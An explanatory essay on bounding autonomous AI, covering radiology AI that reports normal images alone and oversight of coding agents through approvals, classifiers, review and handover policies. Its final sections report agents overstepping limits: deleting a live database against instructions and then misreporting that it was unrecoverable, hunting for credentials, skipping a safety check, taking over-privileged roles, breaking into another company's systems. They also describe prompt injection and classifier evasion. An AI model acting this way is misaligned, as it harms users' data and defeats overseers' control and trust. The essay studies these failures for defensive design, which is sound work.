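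In autonomous reporting, the AI issues the report for any image it rates normal with high confidence, and radiologists read the rest. The AI scores how likely each image is to be abnormal and reports the image as normal if the score is below a chosen threshold. The threshold therefore determines which images the AI reports alone.

Sensitivity is the share of abnormal images that the AI passes to a radiologist, and specificity is the share of normal images that it clears. A stricter threshold for clearing images raises sensitivity, but the AI then clears fewer normal images and saves less time.

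This boundary depends more on the AI than a rule about motorways or refunds under £50 does. If the AI overlooks a tumour, it may also be confident that the image is normal, and then the boundary fails too. A hospital can test for this on old images with known answers. It can also add limits that do not depend on the score, such as accepting only adults or only certain views of the chest.

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial product on X-rays of 1,529 adults from four hospitals in and around Copenhagen. Three chest radiologists classified 1,100 of the X-rays as abnormal. The AI flagged 1,090 of these, a sensitivity of 99.1%, and missed only one of the 617 with a critical finding. It cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays (28%), but these were only 7.8% of all the X-rays.

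Of the 130 images the AI reported as normal, ten, or about one in 13, were abnormal. A patient who receives a normal report would probably care more about this figure than about the 99.1%.

The hospitals' original reports identified 72.3% of the abnormal images and 93.5% of the critical ones. This comparison probably overstates the AI's advantage, because a radiologist may leave an old or harmless change out of a report, and the AI reached its high sensitivity partly by not clearing 72% of the normal images.

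### The trade-off per 1,000 images

Plesner's group then tried several thresholds. *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024) covers one image from each of 1,961 patients at four Danish hospitals. This time the AI could clear images with certain minor findings as well as normal ones, and the researchers called both kinds "unremarkable". About 37% of the images were unremarkable, and the rest were "remarkable".

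The table scales the results to 1,000 images. At an assumed one minute per image, a radiologist would need 16 hours and 40 minutes to read them all.

| AI's sensitivity | 99.9% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unremarkable images cleared | 91 | 175 | 196 |
| Remarkable images cleared by mistake | 0.6 | 6 | 13 |
| Reading time saved | 92 min | 182 min | 209 min |

Relaxing the threshold from 99.9% to 99.0% saves another 90 minutes and lets through nearly six more remarkable images, or about 16 minutes saved per extra miss. Relaxing it further to 98.0% saves only 27 more minutes for another six misses, or about four minutes each. A hospital could reasonably accept the first change and refuse the second.

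The harm from a miss depends on which finding is missed. The hospitals' own reports missed findings in about 81 of every 1,000 images. One of the radiologists judged 51 of these misses clinically insignificant and seven critical. When the researchers set the AI to the same overall sensitivity as the reports, it made almost twice as many critical misses. At sensitivities of 95.4% and above, the AI's critical misses were no more common than those in the reports. Plesner, quoted by HCPLive, explains that radiologists interpret an image in light of the patient's condition and the AI does not. He concludes that an AI has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it can replace one.

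A hospital would also want to know how many of the AI's misses a radiologist would have caught, because only those make patients worse off than before. If the AI and the radiologists tend to overlook the same faint signs, that number could be small. Both Danish studies used old images, so nobody acted on the AI's reports. Plesner told the Radiological Society of North America that hospitals should try the method on new patients before anyone recommends it for wide use.

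The saving also depends heavily on the patients. *Accuracy of an artificial intelligence-enabled diagnostic assistance device* (Kumar, Patel and colleagues, 2024) examined 522 chest X-rays that general practitioners and outpatient clinics had requested from an English hospital trust. Almost 88% were normal, compared with 28% in the first Danish study. If the AI from that study performed equally well on these patients, then of every 1,000 images it would clear about 245 normal ones instead of 78, and miss about one abnormal one instead of six or seven. It might not perform as well, because disease in outpatients may be at an earlier stage and harder to see.

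### Products in use in 2026

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, was the first such product to gain European certification. Its CE mark allows it to be sold in the European Union as a class IIb medical device, the second-highest risk class. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* reports that the imaging company Sectra now owns Oxipit.

Oxipit estimates that ChestLink can automate between 15% and 40% of a hospital's daily chest X-ray reporting. That is well above the 7.8% in the first Danish study, though a healthier group of patients could explain much of the difference. Before the AI reports on any patients, the company runs it on the hospital's past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many normal images it can identify with high certainty. Each hospital therefore knows in advance how much of its reporting the AI is likely to be able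 to do alone.

One customer is a clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, that does 110,000 chest examinations a year. It uses ChestLink for routine check-ups of employees, drivers and people going to work abroad, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. Most people at such check-ups are presumably healthy, which suits autonomous reporting. Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands, which takes about 23,000 chest X-rays a year, has also adopted ChestLink, according to an Oxipit case study.

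In September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced a class IIb certification for breast screening. Its AI may report a clearly normal mammogram (a breast X-ray) without a radiologist, and at least one radiologist reads each of the remaining mammograms. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* gives Vara's estimate that about 97% of screening images are normal, so AI could save radiologists much more work in screening than in a hospital.

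The UK does not allow AI to read medical images alone. Nash and colleagues explain that its rules on medical radiation require a human to sign off each report. The chest X-ray AI that Queen Victoria Hospital (2026) in England introduced in August only supports the clinicians who write the reports.

The US Food and Drug Administration has given its "breakthrough" designation to a tool that drafts preliminary chest X-ray reports, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). The designation speeds up the agency's review but is not an approval.

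Futurism's *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* reports that Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospitals, would like radiologists to see only the screening images that an AI flags as abnormal, if regulators allowed it. Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that reading by AI alone would immediately cause harm and deaths. Both claims are too broad unless they specify how much confidence is required for the AI to clear an image. The Danish AI made few critical misses when this threshold was strict, but more than the radiologists when the researchers relaxed it far enough.

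### Supervising reports that nobody reads

RAPS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a handbook chapter on medical device regulation, advises supervising a device through continuous oversight and periodic reviews of past results when a person cannot usefully control it in real time. In radiology, a person would have time to check each report before it reached the patient, but checking them all would use up the time the AI had saved.

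Hospitals normally look for mistakes by comparing one radiologist's report with another's. Nash and colleagues point out that this is impossible when no radiologist has written a report. They suggest that radiologists read a random sample of the images the AI has cleared. Waiting for doctors to report harm would probably not be enough, because few incidents with medical devices are reported.

When misses are rare, checking a small sample reveals little. If a hospital had 23,000 chest X-rays a year, about as many as Leiden, and its AI performed as the Danish one did at 99.9% sensitivity, the AI would clear about 2,100 images a year, including about 14 that it should have passed to a radiologist. Radiologists who reread one in ten of the cleared images could expect to find one or two of those misses a year. If the AI's miss rate doubled, they could expect to find about three. But even at the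 original rate, they would find three or more by chance in about one year in six, so the audit could take years to detect the increase.

The hospital could reread every image the AI cleared for the first few months, and only a sample after that. The auditors would have to read more carefully than usual, since ordinary reports also miss findings.

Software can detect other signs that appear sooner. Vara's monitoring system sets the threshold for each screening site and tracks changes in the X-ray machines and in daily performance. If these measures pass preset limits, all of the site's images go back to radiologists. For example, if an AI that usually clears 9% of images suddenly clears 15%, something has probably changed, even if nobody yet knows whether it has missed any disease. This description comes from Vara, which also sells the monitoring system to customers who don't use autonomous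 reporting.

A site can return to full human reading only if it has enough radiologists. A programme that had cut its staff after introducing the AI would build up a backlog. Delays are easier to tolerate in screening than in driving, because most screening images can wait a few days.

### MASAI: one reader or two

An AI can also reduce how many people read an image without replacing them all. European breast screening programmes generally have two radiologists read each mammogram. According to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, this means radiologists interpret hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer. The Swedish trial MASAI tested whether an AI could decide which mammograms needed a second reader.

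*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, software scored each woman's mammograms from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read the 7.2% that scored 10.

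The AI also marked suspicious spots on mammograms that scored 8 or more. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to finish reading the images before switching on the marks. The researchers wanted the score to make radiologists search harder in high-risk images and raise fewer false alarms in low-risk ones.

| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
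| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 | 93 |

In the AI group, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. The time saved may have been less than 44%, because the trial counted readings, not minutes, and the radiologists had to examine the AI's marks. We also can't tell from the trial how many of the extra cancers they found because of the marks and how many because a high score made them look harder.

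The last row gives the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due, or within two years of a woman's last screening. A rise in these cancers would have suggested that the second reader had been catching something important.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to accept the AI method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. It narrowly passed, since the upper end of the interval was an increase of 18%. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presents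 the result as a 12% reduction, but the trial is also consistent with no difference or a modest increase.

The two groups differed by 76 cancers at screening but by only 11 afterwards. Many of the other 65 may have been cancers that the next round of screening would have found at a later stage, and finding those early could help the women. Some might never have caused trouble, and treating those does harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least dangerous type of very early cancer, but a small increase in an intermediate type that could include some unnecessary diagnoses. Later screening rounds should help to settle this.

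### What the remaining reader does

The AI in MASAI decided only whether a second radiologist would read a mammogram. It could not send a woman home or recall her. If it gave a low score to a mammogram with a visible tumour, one radiologist could still find it. Under Vara's certification, nobody would look at a mammogram that the AI rated clearly normal.

The radiologists also corrected the AI when it overestimated risk. It labelled 655 examinations, about 1.2%, as extra high risk. The radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of them. Recalling the rest would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 who were called back.

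The single reader was not a fully independent check, because someone who knows that the AI has rated an image low risk may search it less carefully. The interval cancers suggest this did no serious harm in the trial. But all the trial's radiologists worked in one region of Sweden, most were experienced, and they used one AI and one make of X-ray machine. Gommers said the study does not support replacing professionals with AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use the method.

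### When patients, machines or software change

A threshold that works today may work less well after the hospital buys a new scanner or starts to serve different patients. A software update can also change which images score above the threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares how two versions of a mammography AI scored the same cancers. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. If a programme sent only the mammograms with the top score to two readers, installing the update would change which women got a second reader, even though the programme's rule stayed the same.

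This change would have helped, but another update could lower some scores. A hospital could test each new version on its own past images, as Oxipit does when it first installs ChestLink.

Nash and colleagues also report that some studies found lower sensitivity in ethnic minority groups, and they want hospitals to monitor each group separately. Separate monitoring makes the samples even smaller. In the example above, the audit found one or two misses a year among all patients, so it could provide almost no information about a group that made up a tenth of them. MASAI did not record ethnicity, so it cannot provide this information either.

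### Who answers for a missed disease

The instructions for most radiology AI make the professional who uses it responsible for decisions made with it. Nash and colleagues doubt that this can apply when no professional has seen the image. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital that chose to use the product. Courts have not yet settled the question.

When writing a report, a radiologist considers why the patient came as well as what the image shows. In Nash and colleagues' example, a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal. An AI that sees only the image could correctly report it as normal and still falsely reassure the doctor. Under their proposed procedure, the doctor can ask for a radiologist's opinion, which helps if the report is clearly labelled as written by an AI. A hospital could also exclude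 patients with such symptoms from AI-only reading from the start.

Patients may not want autonomous reports. Nash and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported using AI in radiology but only 5% endorsed autonomous AI. UK data protection law may also require hospitals to let patients opt out, and hospitals would save less time as more patients did so.

### The images left for radiologists

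Bainbridge's objection that automation takes away the easy parts of a job applies here too. At the 99.0% threshold in the second Danish study, the share of remarkable images in the radiologists' queue would rise from 63% to 76%. Nash and colleagues worry that this could tire radiologists and lead to more mistakes. Radiologists who rarely see a normal chest might also become less confident about calling one normal, and trainees would have fewer chances to learn what normal looks like, which can be harder than recognising disease. These concerns are plausible, but Nash and colleagues cite no measurements of these effects.

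Their suggested remedies include more frequent breaks, teaching lists with selected normal images and, as at the refund desk, returning a random selection of cleared cases. The returned images could also serve as the audit sample if the radiologists can't tell which ones they are. At the 99.0% threshold, returning one in ten cleared images would take about 18 of the 182 minutes saved per 1,000 images.

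## Coding agents and the actions that need approval

An AI that reads X-rays does much the same thing with every image, so a hospital can limit it by choosing which images it may report on its own. A coding agent takes many different actions within one task. Opening a file does no harm, but a mistaken command can delete a database. It is therefore easier to limit the agent by choosing which actions it may take on its own than by choosing which whole tasks it may do.

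### How a coding agent works

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands on a computer. A programmer gives it a task, such as fixing a bug that stops customers from resetting their passwords. The agent then works in a loop:

1. The model reads the task and the results so far, and proposes an action, such as searching the code for the word "password".
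2. The software around the model either carries out the action or first asks the programmer to approve it.
3. The result, such as a list of files or an error message, goes back to the model, which proposes the next action.

When the agent finishes, its changes usually go to the team as a pull request, a proposal to add them to the shared code. A colleague reviews the request and merges it if satisfied.

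A coding agent stops during its run whenever it needs a person's approval, and the finished code then waits for a reviewer. Removing the approval stops can lengthen the wait for review, because an agent that never waits for approval produces more code in the same time.

### What approval rates show about attention

Claude Code is a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Its default settings originally required the programmer to approve every file edit and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. This was cautious, but it meant nobody could start a large task and walk away.

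Users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97%. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

A high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of the commands were safe, a perfectly careful user would approve 97% of them. The comparison with plans suggests inattention but does not prove it, since people can dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety. To find out whether users are paying attention, someone has to plant a bad request and see whether they approve it.

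Anthropic paid for a study in which 1,053 testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew that researchers were evaluating them but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. An automatic classifier, a second AI model that decides whether to allow a command, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

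The testers rejected only six commands that the classifier would have allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session rejected it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered at least 50 requests. This looks like fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Those who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start.

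Programmers may be more careful with their own projects than the testers, who had no code of their own at risk. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in showing that its classifier worked better than manual approval. But even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would still miss most of them.

Asking for approval less often may not be enough alone, because even the testers who had answered few requests missed about five in six dangerous commands. A request that needs careful thought probably also has to look different from a routine one and include an explanation of what the command would do.

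### Why users stop checking

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, attribute part of the problem to the user's double role. A programmer using an agent is trying to finish a piece of work and is also responsible for supervising the agent that does it. Each approval request interrupts the programmer's progress on the work to have them check the agent. The agent also produces plans, commands and results faster than the programmer can read them.

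Programmers cope by taking shortcuts. They may treat the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues add that Bainbridge's argument about fading skills also applies to people who regularly leave the thinking to an agent.

The paper's proposed remedies include deliberate pauses at important decisions, displays that help users understand the task again after losing track, and rotating staff before they tire. It is a position paper and does not test these remedies. Some of its evidence about declining skills comes from other activities, such as writing essays with a chatbot, so it is less certain how quickly programmers lose the ability to supervise an agent.

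Many users have already stopped approving each step. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users let the agent run for longer without approval but interrupted it more often. These users had moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop supervision. The more frequent interruptions suggest that they were still watching, but do not show how many mistakes they noticed in time.

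### When code arrives faster than reviewers can read it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the second bottleneck at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The company paid for AI coding tools without limiting their use, and gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

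| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in a typical (median) pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

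The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without a comment. A silent approval can follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but if reviewers had kept examining code as closely as before, reviews with comments should have increased along with pull requests. It seems more likely that reviewers could read only a fairly fixed amount of code closely and dealt with the rest more quickly.

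On these figures, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold, because the total tripled while the unreviewed share rose from 11% to 32%. After the target was announced, pull requests labelled as written by AI also took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to merging than comparable ones by the same developers. The company therefore faced both sides of the supervisor's dilemma, since some code waited for people and much of the rest got little or no human checking.

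The available measures of quality hardly changed. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human review may have been catching few serious faults, or the AI reviewers may have caught them instead. The harm may also take longer to appear, for example as code that nobody understands well enough to change. He and colleagues can rule out a sudden collapse in quality but cannot choose between these explanations.

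They also can't be sure how much of the extra output AI caused, because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the company, they estimate that AI use raised a developer's output by about 46%. They expect smaller gains elsewhere because the company was unusually keen on AI.

He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which pull requests may go through without human review, and keeping track of the code that people no longer read. AI reviewers might then handle corrections to a help page alone, while a person would still review changes to the payment system. The team could have people check a sample of the changes that only AI reviewed, as hospitals can with X-rays that AI reports alone. Without such a rule, whether a change gets careful attention may depend on whether a reviewer has time when it arrives.

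### Drawing the boundary by consequence

If a coding agent deletes the only copy of a file, the programmer can't correct the mistake, however closely they are watching, so they have to check the command before it runs. They can leave an edit until the final review if an earlier version of the file is saved, because they can restore it.

Claude Code's "auto mode" uses this difference. Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, and announced in October that it would extend it to most of its Claude apps. As Anthropic describes it, the mode sorts actions into three groups:

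| Action | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot change anything | Reading or searching files | Runs without a check |
| Edits a file inside the project | Rewriting a function | Runs without a check, because the programmer can review and reverse it |
| Anything else | Shell commands, web requests, edits outside the project | The classifier checks it first |

By default, the classifier has more than twenty rules for blocking actions. They cover destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, relying on untrusted code or services, and bypassing safeguards on shared systems. An organisation can add its own rules and list the outside systems it trusts.

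The same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on where it acts. Sending code to the team's private storage is routine, but sending it to a public website could expose trade secrets, so Anthropic's classifier checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, the classifier also receives details of what would be lost.

The classifier also has to decide whether the user authorised the action. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in the code). The agent began deleting branches from the shared server, when the user may have meant only those on their own computer. The classifier should block this because the request was vague and the deletion could not be undone.

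A second AI now gives the approvals that the user used to give. When it blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user decides instead. The user is thus on the loop, rather than in it, for most of the run.

In *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, Cheng and Cheng (2026) propose a boundary that keeps more decisions with people. A person would have to respond when an action had a large financial or operational effect, when the model's confidence was low, or when regulations required it. They also suggest that if people repeatedly approve similar actions, the organisation might safely automate them. That would be risky if people approve almost everything without reading it, because their approvals would then provide little evidence of whether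 the actions were safe.

Programmers can also change which actions need approval depending on the job. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when needed. When he has an agent review a colleague's code, he goes back to approving each review himself, since a mistake would affect another team.

### How many dangerous actions get through

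The classifier first runs a quick check that errs on the side of blocking, then a slower check that re-evaluates whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 actions from its staff's sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

The first check alone would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the excessive ones. With the second check, the system blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of the excessive ones. Adding the second check therefore reduces unnecessary blocks from 850 to 40 per 10,000 ordinary actions, but raises the number of missed excessive actions from three or four to about nine out of 52. Because there were only 52 excessive actions, the true miss rate with both checks could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

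In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, someone who asks an agent to tidy a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history. Such cases are harder than the clearly dangerous commands in the study with paid testers, of which the classifier missed 11%.

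Anthropic wrote that replacing careful manual approval with the classifier was "arguably a regression", and that the mode was mainly for people who would otherwise skip the checks. In a later post, it made the stronger claim that the classifier is safer than the way a typical user handles requests. Both statements can be true if few users are careful. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

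The later post also compares real sessions that a safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

### Where to place a fixed number of checks

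Requiring approval only for actions that could be harmful or irreversible does not ensure that the agent builds what the user wanted. A series of harmless, reversible edits can still move the program away from that goal. Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, analyse when a person with time for only a few checks should make them.

In their model, an agent produces a piece of work in a fixed number of stages, and the person can review it after some of them. The agent does not fully know what the person wants. The main assumptions are:

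- The expected error in each new stage grows with the number of stages since the last check, and does not depend on anything else.
- A check reduces the errors made since the previous check by a fixed proportion.
- Later checks cost more, because the person has to read everything produced so far.

The best schedule minimises the remaining error plus the effort of reading. If reading took no effort, the checks would be almost evenly spaced. Luo and Ding prove that if later checks take more effort, the gaps between checks never get shorter as the work goes on. If the effort rises fast enough, all the checks should come at the very beginning.

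Suppose an agent writes a program in ten stages and the programmer can check it three times. The first stage after a check has an expected error of 1, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. Each check removes three-quarters of the error added since the last check, and reading adds a penalty of 0.3 for each stage in the draft. These numbers are invented, but the penalties follow from one version of Luo and Ding's model.

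| Checks after stages | Remaining error | Reading cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6 and 9 | 5.5 | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| 2, 5 and 9 | 5.75 | 4.8 | 10.55 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 15.7 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 28.75 | 1.8 | 30.55 |

For the first row, the errors in each group of three stages add up to 6, and a check reduces them to 1.5. Three such groups leave 4.5, and the unchecked tenth stage adds 1. The penalty for reading is 0.3 × (3 + 6 + 9) = 5.4. The second row has slightly more error but less reading, and is the best possible schedule for these numbers. The last row does badly because seven stages go unchecked. The theorem guarantees that this schedule is best only if the penalty for reading is more than 6.5 per stage.

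Uneven spacing is better only if the person rereads the whole draft at each check. Programmers often read only what has changed since their last review. In that case, they read the same total amount by the final check however they space the earlier ones, so even spacing is best again. The model also applies only when a later check can repair earlier mistakes, so it doesn't suit actions such as deleting data or making a payment, which still need a check beforehand, whatever the schedule.

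Luo and Ding tested five schedules, each with three checks, on two tasks, with language models in the roles of the agent, the human reviewer and the judge. On 40 samples of academic writing, the schedules scored between 4.86 and 5.06 out of 10, compared with 3.93 for no checks. On ten web pages, checks after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored highest at 7.74, compared with 7.56 for checks after stages 2, 5 and 8, and 4.36 for no checks.

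The experiments give good evidence that some checking helped, but weaker evidence for the rule about spacing. Differences between the best schedules were small compared with the uncertainty, and four of the five schedules followed the rule. The fifth, which put the checks after stages 7, 8 and 9, cost the most on the web pages and scored lower than three of the others. On the writing task, it scored about as well as the best schedule but required much more reading. No people took part, so the results do not show how a tired reviewer would perform.

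The plans that coding agents present before they start serve as an early check in practice. A plan is short, and it is easy to change because the agent has not yet written any code. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that users do think about them.

### When to take control back

A schedule of human checks fixed in advance cannot adjust when an agent starts making mistakes. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studies how recent errors should affect supervision. An agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file, then draw another wrong conclusion from the confusing result. If errors cluster like this, one error is a warning that more may follow.

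They represent this with a Hawkes process, a model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of further events:

current error rate = normal error rate + the fading effects of all past errors

For example, suppose an agent normally makes one error an hour, but each error raises the rate by two an hour, and this increase halves every ten minutes. The rate is three an hour just after an error, two after ten minutes and 1.5 after twenty. If a second error comes after ten minutes, the rate jumps from two to four.

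Yan and colleagues tested whether past errors helped to predict later ones in two sets of records. The first covered coding agents' sessions on five software projects, and the second covered 950 agent runs on other multi-step tasks. In both, a model that used earlier errors predicted new ones better than a similar model that did not. But the test on coding sessions included only 52 errors, and their labels were provisional. A difficult stretch of work could also produce several errors without one causing the next.

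They then built a simulation in which control could pass between a person and an AI. While in control, the person chose how much effort to spend on checking, which made errors less likely to cause more errors. A learning program tried different policies and received a score based on project quality and risk, with deductions for staff time, checking and each handover.

The resulting policy became more likely to return control to the person after a run of errors. When the person was in charge and no errors had occurred for a while, it checked less and became more likely to hand control back to the AI. When the AI started in charge, the policy scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for leaving the AI in charge throughout (higher is better). When the person started in charge, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for leaving the person in charge throughout. A similar policy with no memory of when errors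 had occurred scored −97.2 when the person started in charge, which was worse than leaving the person in charge throughout.

The right amount of human control depended heavily on the assumptions. When errors had half their usual tendency to cause more errors, the policy that started with the AI gave the person control only 0.9% of the time. This rose to 46.4% at the usual tendency and 73.6% at one and a half times that. When human work was more expensive, the person had control less of the time.

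The simulation assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly and that putting more effort into checking helps. Both assumptions are doubtful for a programmer who has approved 50 commands in a row. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that errors could accumulate before a takeover if detection is slow, so it may be worth keeping a person involved even when nothing seems wrong. Their policy also controls only the probability of a handover at any moment, so it cannot serve as an emergency stop.

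A team could use the basic idea without the mathematics. For example, after two failed commands or one false statement about the project, the agent might lose permission to run shell commands until the programmer had looked at its recent work. The region would shrink after errors and grow again after a period without them.

### Boundaries that software must enforce

Telling an agent to stay within limits does not guarantee that it will. Yan and colleagues recall that in July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a live database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered. They regard permissions and separating test systems from live ones as the first line of defence, with adaptive supervision for the remaining risks.

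Anthropic's staff have recorded similar behaviour. One agent got an error when logging in and began searching the computer for other credentials. Another failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skipped the check. Anthropic describes these agents as overeager because they were trying to complete the user's task by means the user had not authorised.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked agents' actions in two later cases inside the company. One agent could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish it on a public website. Another, asked to set up read-only access to billing records, chose a role with full control of the account.

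METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation.

An attacker can also redirect an agent out of its region by hiding instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads, which is called prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of these attacks succeeded against three of its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models without the extra safeguards, so the test shows little about how much protection auto mode adds. In a separate exercise, the classifier missed 7% of attacks designed to defeat it, even after Anthropic had strengthened it.

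A classifier misses some actions it should block. A stricter method is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which it cannot reach other systems. The team can also withhold any credentials the agent does not need. If the agent has no password for the live database and no other way to reach it, it cannot delete the data by misunderstanding an instruction.

Isolation also prevents useful work. Anthropic notes that someone has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks that need network access break the isolation. Programmers who find the limits inconvenient may switch them off, as many already do with approval requests. An organisation can prevent some of this by setting the permission mode centrally, so that individuals cannot loosen the limits on their own.
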